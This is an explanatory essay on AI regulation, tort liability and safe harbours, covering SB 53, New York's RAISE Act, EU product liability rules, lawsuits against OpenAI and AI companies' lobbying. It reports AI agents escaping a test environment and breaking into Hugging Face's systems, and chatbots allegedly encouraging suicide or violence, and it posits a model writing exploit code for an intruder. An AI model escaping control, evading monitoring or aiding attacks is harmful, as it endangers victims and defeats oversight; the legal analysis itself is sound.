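# AI companies' calls for regulation and the question of liability protection

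## What do regulation, liability and safe harbour mean?

OpenAI, Anthropic and several other AI companies have asked legislators to regulate them. Some of the bills and proposals they backed would also have reduced what a developer owes when its systems cause harm. Most of these come from the United States, and the debate over them uses both old legal ideas, such as negligence and immunity, and terms that lawmakers recently coined for AI.

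### Duties before harm, costs after it

Regulation sets duties in advance, so a company can break a regulation even if nobody is hurt. One example is California's law on the most advanced AI models, *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53. It requires a large developer to publish a document describing how it handles severe risks, and to follow it. The developer must also report a serious safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, and must alert an authority within 24 hours if someone faces imminent death or serious injury. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $1 million.

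Under liability, a court decides after someone suffers a loss whether someone else must pay for it. The relevant law is mostly tort law, the rules for remedying harm that one party wrongfully causes another. In the United States this is largely state law, and judges developed much of it case by case. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023) lists its purposes as compensating the injured, deterring harmful conduct and punishing wrongdoers. Through deterrence, liability can also influence conduct before any harm occurs, since a company that expects to pay for accidents has a reason to prevent them. But the company gets no list of precautions and has to guess what a court will later think reasonable.

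Where regulation is thin, tort law governs by default. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Ramakrishnan places AI developers in roughly this situation, calling the advance regulation of their work "anemic". Ramakrishnan defends negligence suits as the main form of AI liability but doesn't think lawsuits are enough. The fear of being sued gives developers a reason not to investigate new dangers, or not to disclose them, and society depends heavily on developers to find those dangers. Ramakrishnan therefore wants regulation as well, with government bodies or credibly neutral experts checking that developers look for risks and reduce them. On this view, regulation and liability each make up for the other's weaknesses, which matters when a bill offers one in exchange for the other.

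### A hospital sues a developer

Suppose an intruder wants to break into a hospital's network and asks an AI model for help. The model finds a weakness in the hospital's remote-access software and writes code to exploit it. The intruder gets in and disables the computers. For nine days the staff work on paper, cancel operations and send ambulances elsewhere, and one patient dies after a delayed transfer. The hospital sues the company that built the model.

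The case is invented but plausible. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites AI companies' own security analyses indicating that malicious actors and state-associated groups already use AI tools in cyber operations. The intruder is the obvious wrongdoer, but may be abroad, unknown or penniless. The hospital can't sue the model either, because an AI system is property under current law and has no legal duties of its own, as *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) explains. The remaining possible defendants are the people and companies behind the model.

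The hospital's most natural claim is negligence, meaning that the developer caused harm by failing to take reasonable care. The hospital must prove four things.

The hospital must show that the developer owed it a duty. It never bought anything from the developer, but that probably doesn't defeat its claim, because the duty doesn't come from a contract. An essay in Lawfare, a publication on law and security, describes a general duty to take reasonable care not to injure other people or damage their property, which a company owes to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk.

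The hospital must then show breach, meaning that the developer fell below the standard of care, the level of precaution that a court expects of a reasonable company in its position. The hospital's lawyers might argue that a reasonable developer tests a model's hacking ability before release, trains it to refuse requests like the intruder's and watches for accounts that keep making them. The developer's lawyers might reply that it did all this and the intruder got round these measures, or that no competitor does more. A court judging a surgeon can look to the care and prudence usual in the medical profession. Software has no comparably settled standard, which is partly why lawyers have struggled to build negligence cases against software developers, according to Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, an essay on AI policy. The lack of a settled standard also makes it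 hard for a developer to know in advance whether it has done enough.

Causation has two parts. The hospital must show that the attack would have failed if the developer had taken reasonable care, which is difficult if the intruder could have got the same code from a rival model or a hacking forum. It must also show proximate cause, meaning that the link between the developer's carelessness and the harm is direct enough for the law to count. Defendants are typically liable only for injuries they could reasonably have anticipated. Here the harm came through an intruder's deliberate crime, so the two sides would argue over how foreseeable that crime was.

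Finally, the hospital must show harm of a kind that courts recognise. The patient's death is an injury to a person, for which the family may have its own claim. The hospital's lost income from cancelled operations is harder to recover, because courts have been less willing to hear negligence claims for purely economic loss. If the hospital wins, it can recover compensatory damages, which aim to restore it to the position it was in before the harm. In rare cases of especially bad conduct, it can also recover punitive damages.

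Strict liability removes the second of these disputes, because the defendant pays for the harm it caused whether or not it was careful. AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* gives the use of dynamite as a standard example, and notes that injured people don't have to prove a specific careless act, for which the evidence may not exist. The hospital would still have to prove causation and damage. Ramakrishnan objects to making this the main rule for AI because of the benefits that the developer doesn't capture. A model that can find a weakness for an intruder can also find it for the hospital's own technicians, and most of the value of repairing it goes to the hospital and its patients. Under negligence, a court can weigh such benefits when it decides whether releasing the model was reasonable. Strict liability would make the developer pay for the break-ins without taking the value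 of the repairs into account.

Product liability, which the Congressional Research Service classes as a form of strict liability, lets someone injured by a defective product recover from the commercial seller without proving carelessness. The plaintiff has to show that the defendant was in the business of selling such products and sold this one, that the product was defective when sold, and that the defect caused the injury. This would let the hospital focus its argument on the model, whose safeguards failed, and worry less about what happened inside the company. Sharkey (2024), in *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, sees promise in this shift from developers' "often-opaque" practices to the defects themselves. But a model may not count as a product. The influential restatement of product liability law that Mukherjee and Chang cite defines a product as tangible property, and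 a model that answers questions over the internet doesn't fit that definition well. A model that its developer gives away free, or uses only in-house, may also have no seller.

### Who the new rules cover

The new AI laws single out frontier models, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for California legislators, describes as the largest and most powerful AI systems. SB 53 itself defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros), including those used for later fine-tuning. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained such a model or has started to. A large frontier developer also had, together with its affiliates, more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

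In California, a frontier developer's obligations depend on its size. Every frontier developer must publish basic facts about a new model, report serious incidents and refrain from materially false statements about catastrophic risk. Only large developers must publish a full risk document, and only they are subject to the civil penalty. New York has moved closer to California's approach. Its RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*), at first defined large developers by computing power. An amendment replaced that test with one based on revenue (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*).

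California's legislators knew that computing power is an imperfect proxy for danger. They wrote into SB 53 that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks too, and they told a state department to review the definitions every year. At the federal level, a June 2026 executive order set up a voluntary scheme in which developers give the government early access to "covered frontier models". The threshold for these models is classified, and the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) points out that the order contains no public definition of the term.

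The risk document that large developers must publish is called a safety framework, or a "frontier AI framework" in SB 53. It describes how the developer decides that a model has become dangerous, what it does in response, how it protects the model from theft, and when it brings in outside assessors. Companies wrote such documents before any law required them, and Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025. California now requires large developers to publish one but leaves most of the content to them. The state can penalise a developer for breaking its own framework, but it is much less clear whether it could penalise one for writing a framework that covers every required topic and promises very little.

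Frameworks also cover a narrow range of harms. SB 53 concerns catastrophic risk, which the California Legislature defined as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also help to make or release a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escape its developer's or user's control, or carry out a cyberattack or a serious crime "with no meaningful human oversight". The hospital attack, with one death and nine days on paper, falls far below the threshold. Even if it had killed 60 patients, it would probably still fall outside the definition as long as a human intruder was steering the model throughout. A developer could therefore follow its framework fully without having considered this kind of attack.

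The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), has the most direct federal role in testing these models. It began as the AI Safety Institute, and by October 2026 it had changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI. Documents from before that change use the name CAISI.

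CAISI measures what models can do, especially in hacking, biology and chemical weapons, and helps industry develop voluntary standards. It reached testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 and with Google, Microsoft and xAI in 2026, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. These agreements are also voluntary, and the tasks listed on NIST's page for the center do not include licensing models or blocking their release.

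The center is also small. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), an Associated Press report, puts its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets. In early November it had no permanent director and had stopped publishing its findings on how safely particular systems performed. It still does some of its work in public, and later that month it asked for comments on NIST's draft guidance *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), which is about measuring how much a model adds to what its user could do anyway. All this matters for liability because a law could reward developers for passing federal tests or meeting federal standards, which would make sense only if someone had the staff and independence to make the tests demanding.

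### How a statute can reach into a lawsuit

A safe harbour protects a party from some liability if it meets stated conditions. For example, a statute might say that a developer that publishes a safety framework and follows it doesn't have to pay for attacks that other people commit with its models. If a hospital sued over such an attack, the developer would show the court its framework and records, and the hospital could lose even with good evidence that a reasonable company would have done more. In weaker versions, compliance merely counts in the developer's favour. Immunity bars the claim altogether, so the court never considers how careful the developer was. In practice, a safe harbour with very easy conditions is close to immunity.

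Preemption occurs when a higher government's law displaces a lower one's, usually when federal law displaces state law. Tort law is mostly state law, so an act of Congress could end the hospital's suit without mentioning hospitals or negligence. Whether it did would depend largely on the drafting, because a federal statute can displace state law entirely or only in part. States can also preempt local law, as California's SB 53 does for local rules adopted in 2025 or later on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk.

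A savings clause lists what a new statute does not change. SB 53 has a broad one, under which its duties add to those in other laws and "do not limit any rights or remedies under existing law". The hospital therefore keeps any claim it had in California before SB 53.

A private right of action lets an injured person sue under a statute that otherwise only a public authority could enforce. New York's RAISE Act doesn't create one, as Morrison Foerster notes in *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*. In California, only the Attorney General can seek penalties for breaches of the developer's safety duties under SB 53, though employees can sue under its separate whistleblower rules. Without a private right of action, the hospital can't sue for a breach of the statute, but it can still sue for negligence unless some other provision prevents it.

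A clause that sounds protective may protect a developer very little. Under SB 53, a developer can choose to follow a federal incident-reporting standard that California has approved, and the state will then deem it in compliance with California's own reporting rules. This saves the developer from filing two sets of paperwork but doesn't affect the hospital's claim for damages.

### Two requests in one

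A company that asks for rules may also be asking for compliance with them to be a complete defence to lawsuits. These are separate requests, and a legislature can grant either without the other. California's SB 53 imposes rules without providing that defence. It sets out what large developers must publish, report and follow, and its savings clause leaves injured people's claims unchanged. A legislature could also grant immunity without imposing any safety duties.

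Requests for regulation and for liability protection tend to come together because both answer the same complaint, that nobody can say beforehand what counts as reasonable care in building an AI model. A developer can fairly argue that if lawmakers have decided which precautions are worth taking, a jury should not demand different ones after an accident. The hospital's lawyers can reply that lawmakers may have meant their rules as a minimum, written them before models could do what this one did, or been thinking of weapons and runaway systems rather than a human burglar using a capable AI model. With clear rules, the developer would know what it must do before release. Whether following them should also decide the hospital's claim is a separate question, and a bill's sponsors need to defend their answer to it on its own merits.

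## What can an AI developer be held liable for today?

The hospital would sue under ordinary tort law, which applies to AI developers as it does to carmakers. California is a sensible place to test the claim, because OpenAI and Anthropic are headquartered there and its courts already have dozens of lawsuits against OpenAI. Most of those suits are at an early stage, when a judge deciding whether a claim can proceed assumes that the plaintiff's account is true and asks only whether the law would then provide a remedy.

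### Answering for someone else's crime

California's Civil Code makes people responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care. But under *Brown v. USA Taekwondo*, a 2021 decision of the California Supreme Court, a defendant that did not create a danger generally has no duty to protect others from it, unless it has a special relationship with the victim or the wrongdoer. The hospital has no such relationship with the developer, so its best argument is that the developer helped create the danger by offering the public a skilled hacking assistant. The developer would reply that it only failed to stop someone else's crime.

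Two older California cases reached opposite results. In *Weirum v. RKO General* (1975), a radio station offered a prize to the first listener to find a disc jockey who was driving around Los Angeles. Teenagers racing after the disc jockey forced another motorist off the road and killed him. The California Supreme Court held the station liable because its contest had made reckless driving foreseeable. In *Modisette v. Apple* (2018), a driver using Apple's FaceTime video-calling app crashed into a family's car and killed a child. The family argued that Apple should have designed the app to lock at driving speed. An appeals court ruled that Apple owed the family no duty and that the link between the phone's design and the crash was too remote.

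The hospital's case falls between these two. FaceTime only distracted a driver, whereas the model found the weakness and wrote the code. But the radio station urged its listeners to hurry, while a developer that trains its model to refuse such requests hasn't encouraged the break-in. The intruder also meant to do harm, unlike the teenagers. A court would probably look hard at what the developer knew. AI companies' published accounts of criminals using their models would help the hospital, because a company that has described such attacks can't easily call the next one unforeseeable. That gives some support to Ramakrishnan's worry that fear of lawsuits discourages disclosure.

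A woman sued OpenAI in federal court in Florida, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged the mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the suit, arguing that it could not have foreseen what the shooter planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the attack, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

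That argument is weaker when the developer has reason to worry about a particular user. In April 2026 a woman sued OpenAI anonymously in San Francisco, saying that her ex-boyfriend had used ChatGPT to harass her. Edelson PC's *Jane Doe v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026) includes a claim of negligent entrustment, which means giving something dangerous to someone you know, or should know, is unfit to use it. Judge Harold Kahn ordered OpenAI to keep the man's account locked until a hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). The emergency order did not settle any question of damages. The hospital could use this theory only if the developer had some earlier sign of trouble from the intruder's account.

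To prove causation in California, the hospital would have to show that the developer's carelessness was a substantial factor in the harm. It normally wasn't if the same harm would have happened anyway, so the hospital would need the intruder's conversation logs, which the developer holds, and an expert to explain what the intruder could have done without the model's help. A practised criminal might have needed only one more afternoon, while a novice might have failed. Causation is easier to prove the further the model is ahead of the free alternatives, so frontier developers face the greatest risk on this point.

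If the hospital did win, the intruder's disappearance wouldn't necessarily reduce its award. In California, a negligent defendant can owe all of a victim's economic damages even when others share the blame. This is one reason a plaintiff would sue a wealthy developer that played a fairly small part in the harm.

### Is a chatbot a product?

Under product liability, the hospital would not have to prove carelessness, and in California both buyers and bystanders can sue. But the model has to count as a product, and courts have long distinguished objects from the ideas they contain. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people became severely ill after relying on a published guide to wild mushrooms. A federal appeals court refused to treat the guide's contents as a product, though it suggested that software that fails to work as designed might count as one.

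The best-known ruling on a chatbot came in a suit by Megan Garcia, whose 14-year-old son died by suicide in 2024. She sued Character Technologies, which runs the companion chatbot service Character.AI. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway, of the federal court in Orlando, let most of her claims proceed. Conway treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas expressed in its conversations. She also declined, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was constitutionally protected speech. In January 2026, before a jury heard the case, Character Technologies and its co-defendant, Google, agreed to settle it along with similar suits from other states, so the ruling remains one trial judge's preliminary view.

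The parents of Adam Raine, a California teenager, are suing OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT caused their son's suicide. MLex's *Artificial Intelligence*, a litigation tracker, lists their claims as strict liability and negligence over the chatbot's design and warnings, wrongful death, and unfair competition. In February 2026, a San Francisco court coordinated twelve such cases so that one judge could manage them together. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) explains that some of the plaintiffs are survivors who say ChatGPT damaged their own mental health.

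The group had grown to 33 lawsuits by 1 December and is now before Judge Ethan Schulman, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service, which would take it outside product liability law. The families reply that they are challenging design decisions, such as putting emotional intimacy ahead of safety. Even if OpenAI wins that point, it will still have to answer the negligence claims.

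The same dispute would arise in the hospital's case. The developer would argue that the intruder's code is only information, like the text of the mushroom guide. The hospital would respond that its complaint is about missing safeguards, and it could add that code, unlike a page about mushrooms, carries out actions when run.

One of the coordinated cases resembles the hospital's more closely because the victim was not the person using the chatbot. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in August 2025. The executor of her estate alleges that ChatGPT fed his delusions. Soelberg's own estate also sued, and OpenAI failed to halt that suit, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. OpenAI's failure to halt the suit didn't establish that it was at fault.

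Mark Walters, a radio host, sued OpenAI for defamation in Georgia after ChatGPT falsely linked him to embezzlement. In May 2025 the court ruled for OpenAI without a trial, in a rare decision on the evidence. It gave several reasons, including that Walters had not shown what a reasonable developer would have done differently, while OpenAI had worked to reduce errors and warned users about them. Defamation has its own rules, but the hospital would also need evidence of what counts as reasonable care, and few people outside the AI companies are well placed to provide it.

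### Which losses count

Even a careless developer may owe nothing for some of the hospital's losses. In 2015, a leak from a gas storage site near Los Angeles forced thousands of households to leave their homes, and local businesses lost customers. In *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), the California Supreme Court refused to let those businesses recover lost income because the leak had not caused them personal injury or property damage. The court saw no principled way to limit such claims, since when a business loses trade, its suppliers lose trade too.

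This rule doesn't affect the family of the patient who died, but the hospital is in a weaker position. If the attack ruined its computers, the hospital could claim for them and probably for the income it lost as a result. If the intruder only locked its files, the two sides would argue over whether unusable data counts as damaged property. This matters for AI because a cyberattack can cost its victims a lot of money without injuring anyone or breaking any machines.

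### California's suit over the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out of a supposedly isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI announced the incident on 21 July. On 16 November, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI, as Boone reported in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026).

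The California Attorney General's Office says in its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that the attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents. California alleges that OpenAI left safeguards off its experimental models, broke its own internal policies and ignored or missed signs that agents had already escaped. It says OpenAI has admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. According to CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026), Attorney General Bonta also accuses the company of obstructing his investigation by answering subpoenas with little beyond public material and redacted messages.

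These are one side's claims. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told Boone that the suit appears to single out OpenAI over a challenge every major AI lab has identified. Pusateri said the company had since published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards.

OpenAI can't blame this harm on an intervening human criminal, but it could still say that nobody foresaw what the agents would do. Mukherjee and Chang warn that an AI system's autonomy can hide the human choices behind it and so shield the people who made them. They suggest that courts examine how a system pursued its goals, what it could predict and what safeguards it had, and then trace each contribution to a person or company. California argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to test models it knew to be dangerous in an environment with known kinds of weakness and poor oversight.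 If the evidence supports this, the agents' unpredictability would count as a reason for OpenAI to have taken more care.

California's suit relies on its unfair competition law and on public nuisance, both much older than generative AI. The unfair competition law covers deceptive business practices, and Bonta says OpenAI's assurances about safety were deceptive. The penalty is at most $2,500 per violation, but courts can count a great many violations. A public nuisance is a condition that harms the community at large. A California appeals court relied on this doctrine to make paint companies pay for removing lead paint they had promoted while knowing its dangers. Product liability would fit badly, because agents in a company's own test environment have no buyer. California's complaint places the agents in a research environment, though Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General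 Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes a model that OpenAI "released".

Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up the profits from them. Neither order would compensate Hugging Face or anyone else whose systems the agents entered. To be compensated, they would have to bring their own claims, which the economic loss rule might bar.

Other states have also relied mainly on consumer protection law. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October, mainly alleging that it called its products safe when they were harmful, according to Bernard and Hendrix's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). Iowa added a count over the testing of autonomous agents. Florida had gone further in June by also pleading negligence and strict liability and naming OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as a defendant. It seeks damages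 and up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026).

### What the state frontier laws add

SB 53 took effect in January 2026, before the agents broke into Hugging Face, but OpenAI may not have had to report the break-in under it. The law requires developers to report harm from a catastrophic risk, and theft of a model or loss of control over one if somebody dies or is hurt. They must also report a model that deceives them to get round monitoring, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. A break-in that injures nobody could fall outside all of these categories, which helps explain why older and broader laws are useful to a state.

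SB 53's other duties mostly concern disclosure. A large developer must review its safety framework every year and publish any significant change, and the reasons for it, within 30 days. When it releases a new frontier model, it must publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved. It must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from models it uses only internally.

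The hospital can't sue under SB 53, but it might still use the law as evidence. California courts can presume that a defendant was negligent if it broke a statute and the violation harmed someone the statute was meant to protect, in a way the statute was meant to prevent. The hospital would struggle to meet that test, since SB 53 is about catastrophes and one death is far below its threshold. It might do better by showing that the developer broke a promise in its own framework. If the developer had publicly committed to watching for accounts that repeatedly seek hacking help and then didn't, a jury could treat the commitment as good evidence of what the developer thought reasonable.

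New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from 1 January 2027. A large developer will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California allows 15 days in cases without imminent danger. Reports will go to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, and the Attorney General will bring enforcement actions. Amendments cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, which matches California's maximum, and for later violations from $30 million to $3 million. Injured people can't sue under the act itself, but in the version legislators passed in 2025, its duties added to those in other laws and did not limit existing remedies, as in California.

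Illinois has its own frontier safety measure, SB 315. OpenAI supported it after first backing a liability shield in another bill, SB 3444.

Fines of this size are modest for a company with more than $500 million in revenue. A single wrongful death verdict can exceed $1 million, and a suit on behalf of many victims can cost far more. Private lawsuits may therefore be a larger financial threat to a developer than fines under the new laws, so any clause that limits those lawsuits is valuable to the developer.

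### Europe's new product liability rules

The European Union planned two liability laws but passed only one. The other, the AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022, covered fault-based claims. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault had caused the system's harmful output. Individuals, companies and public bodies could all have used it. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement, and it did so later that year. Each member state's own law therefore still governs fault-based claims.

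The revised Product Liability Directive survived and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, while older products stay under the 1985 directive. It defines software as a product, including software accessed through the cloud, which settles by legislation the question that divides OpenAI and the families in San Francisco. An AI developer counts as a manufacturer. If the developer is outside the EU, the injured person can also claim against its importer or authorised representative. Free and open-source software is exempt unless it is supplied in the course of a commercial activity. The directive's recitals still exclude pure information, so European lawyers may also dispute whether a claim concerns a product or only information, as in the mushroom case.

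Claimants must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but the directive makes each easier to prove. Someone who presents enough facts to make a claim plausible can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets. If the defendant refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective. It must also presume a defect if the product did not meet mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm, or obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court must presume a defect or a causal link once the claimant shows that it is likely. The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions. They help the injured person, unlike the EU AI Act's presumption of conformity, which helps a company show that it has met that act's requirements.

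*Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) treats both directives as a sign that European institutions recognise how hard it is for injured people to prove a case about an AI system. Under the surviving directive, a third party's act, such as a crime, doesn't reduce the manufacturer's liability if a defect also contributed to the damage. The family of the dead patient would still have to show that the model was defective, meaning it lacked the safety people are entitled to expect. The developer could defend itself by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, though member states may restrict that defence.

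If the attack had happened in Lyon, the hospital would be worse off than the patient's family. Only natural persons can claim under the directive, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, or lost or corrupted data. The directive doesn't cover property used exclusively for professional purposes or data used for professional purposes. The family would have new and fairly strong legal tools against the developer. The hospital would have to rely on French law to recover for its computers and nine days of lost income, without the help the abandoned directive would have offered.

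## When and why have AI companies asked to be regulated?

The largest AI developers began publicly asking for regulation in 2023, a few months after ChatGPT made their work famous. Their requests have since ranged from a licensing agency to a voluntary federal scheme with protection from state law. OpenAI's position has changed the most, and Anthropic's has also changed.

### From licences to SB 1047

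On 16 May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested to a Senate subcommittee that the government consider licensing or registering models above a certain level of capability, with testing before release (Altman, 2023, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*). He also proposed a US or global agency that could grant licences and take them away, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *ChatGPT CEO to Congress* (2023). Under such a system, a company would need a licence to release a powerful model.

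On liability, Senator Josh Hawley suggested guaranteeing injured people a right to sue AI companies. According to the transcript in *Senate Judiciary Subcommittee Hearing on Oversight of AI* (Hendrix, 2023), Altman replied that he thought people could already sue, and that clearer laws would be a good thing. He didn't ask for protection from such suits.

Congress passed no licensing law, so OpenAI's request created no new obligations for the company. In 2024, California State Senator Scott Wiener proposed SB 1047, a harder test of AI companies' support for regulation. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write a safety and security protocol, with tests good enough to give "reasonable assurance" against a catastrophe. A new state agency, the Frontier Model Division, would have issued guidance, and the Attorney General could have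 sued for large penalties before anyone was hurt.

In a letter of 23 July, Anthropic (2024) declined to support the bill unless legislators changed it. It objected mainly to enforcement before any harm had occurred. It argued that AI safety was too young a field for fixed rules and that the state might be wrong about which precautions work. As an example, it said its leaders had spent months drafting an internal safety policy, and the first product launch under that policy still exposed many ambiguities.

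Anthropic wanted to rely on liability instead. Developers would have to publish a protocol and be honest about whether they followed it, but each would decide what went into it. If a protocol that fell short of best practice materially contributed to a catastrophe, the developer would share liability even if someone else had misused the model. Anthropic argued that a laptop's maker can't prevent a terrorist from using it to plan an attack, but an AI developer can train a model to refuse to help. It concluded that developers "owe a duty to investigate potentially catastrophic downstream uses" and to take reasonable measures against them. The hospital's lawyers could use that sentence, though Anthropic was writing about mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage.

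Under Anthropic's proposal, the quality of the protocol would have been one factor in deciding whether the developer had taken reasonable care. It could have counted for or against the developer in court, so the proposal was not a request for a safe harbour. But Anthropic also wanted to remove most of the state's power to act on a poor protocol before harm occurred. Unless a catastrophe was imminent, the state could have penalised a developer for having no protocol, failing to implement one or lying about it, but not for writing a weak one.

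Legislators accepted many of these changes, but not all. They dropped the proposed agency and narrowed the state's power to act before harm occurred. On 21 August, Anthropic (2024) told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits now "likely outweigh its costs", though it said it wasn't certain. One benefit it cited was the link between liability and the quality of a company's safety protocol. It still worried that the Attorney General could seek court orders before any harm occurred, and that the rules for auditors were unclear.

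On the same day, OpenAI (2024) opposed SB 1047. It argued that Congress and federal agencies should regulate frontier models because the risks concern national security, and that a "patchwork of state laws" would slow innovation and drive companies out of California. Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024) reports Wiener's reply that OpenAI had not criticised a single provision. That is slightly unfair, since OpenAI did object to giving state agencies responsibility for weapons risks. But its complaint was almost entirely about who should regulate, and it offered no amendments that would have made the bill acceptable. Newsom vetoed the bill in September.

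A month later, Anthropic's *The case for targeted regulation* urged governments to act within 18 months. Anthropic asked for published safety policies with some way to verify them, incentives to make those policies effective, and simple rules. It preferred a federal law, which could displace state laws, but wanted states to act if Congress was too slow. In August it had named stronger liability for catastrophes as one possible incentive, but in October it did not mention liability by name and said it was unsure which mechanism would be best.

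### OpenAI asks for relief from state law

In early 2025 the new Trump administration invited suggestions for an AI action plan. In OpenAI's response of 13 March, its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, proposed a "purely voluntary" partnership in which companies would share knowledge of their models with the federal government (Lehane, 2025). In return, participants would get "liability protections including preemption" from state rules on frontier model security. Lehane cited SB 1047 as the example and acknowledged in a footnote that only Congress could preempt state law.

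Lehane said in a Bloomberg interview carried by Insurance Journal that part of the incentive for letting the government review models should be that "you don't have to go through the state stuff".

It isn't clear how much protection OpenAI wanted. On a narrow reading, participants would escape only the duties and penalties in state AI safety laws, and the hospital could still sue for negligence. But the word "including" suggests that OpenAI wanted other protections besides preemption, and Lehane also complained of uncertainty from "some state-based liability regimes", which could cover ordinary tort law. On either reading, companies would have gained legal protection without accepting any binding federal duty, whereas Altman had suggested licences two years earlier.

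Other companies answered the same invitation, and Just Security compared several of the responses. Anthropic concentrated on federal testing for national security risks and on export controls. Google also wanted federal law to override state rules on frontier models. It argued that a developer shouldn't be responsible for others' misuse of its model, because it often can't see or control what they do with it. This argument directly contradicts Anthropic's laptop argument of the year before.

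California tried again with SB 53. In August 2025, while the bill was pending, OpenAI (2025) asked Newsom to treat a developer as compliant with state requirements if it had a safety agreement with a federal agency such as CAISI or had signed the European Union's code of practice for AI. OpenAI had already done both, so its proposal would have let it satisfy California's law by continuing with voluntary arrangements. SB 53 contains a much narrower version of this idea, an option to follow a federal incident-reporting standard.

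On 8 September 2025 Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53, praising its reliance on disclosure rather than technical mandates. The law included much of what Anthropic had wanted in 2024, such as more time to report most incidents than the 72 hours allowed under SB 1047. But it left out the link between liability and the quality of a company's safety framework. In its letter to Newsom a year earlier, Anthropic had warned that with transparency alone, companies could "declare very weak safety and security practices" and face only public disapproval. SB 53 penalizes companies that break their promises, but it doesn't provide the stronger incentive that Anthropic had said was essential.

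### States first, then Congress

Both companies asked for more regulation in 2026. In June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that disclosure was no longer enough. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for a system like the Federal Aviation Administration's, with mandatory third-party testing and a government power to block or reverse the release of dangerous models. Each company also published a detailed framework around the same time.

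OpenAI had meanwhile changed its position on state regulation. It now supported Illinois's SB 315, which requires independent audits, rather than the liability shield in SB 3444. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, published on 15 July, Lehane (2026) explained the new approach, which OpenAI calls "reverse federalism". States would pass very similar laws until these amounted to a national standard, which Congress could then adopt. The laws would all require a published safety framework with risk assessments, incident reports and independent audits. Lehane warned states against adding much else, and against taking on national security reviews that federal experts could do better.

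Lehane also wanted a stronger CAISI, so that policy would focus more on preventing harm and less on accountability afterwards. Anthropic had asked California for nearly the opposite in 2024. By the summer of 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic wanted more control before harm occurs, but this leaves open how much liability they think should remain afterwards.

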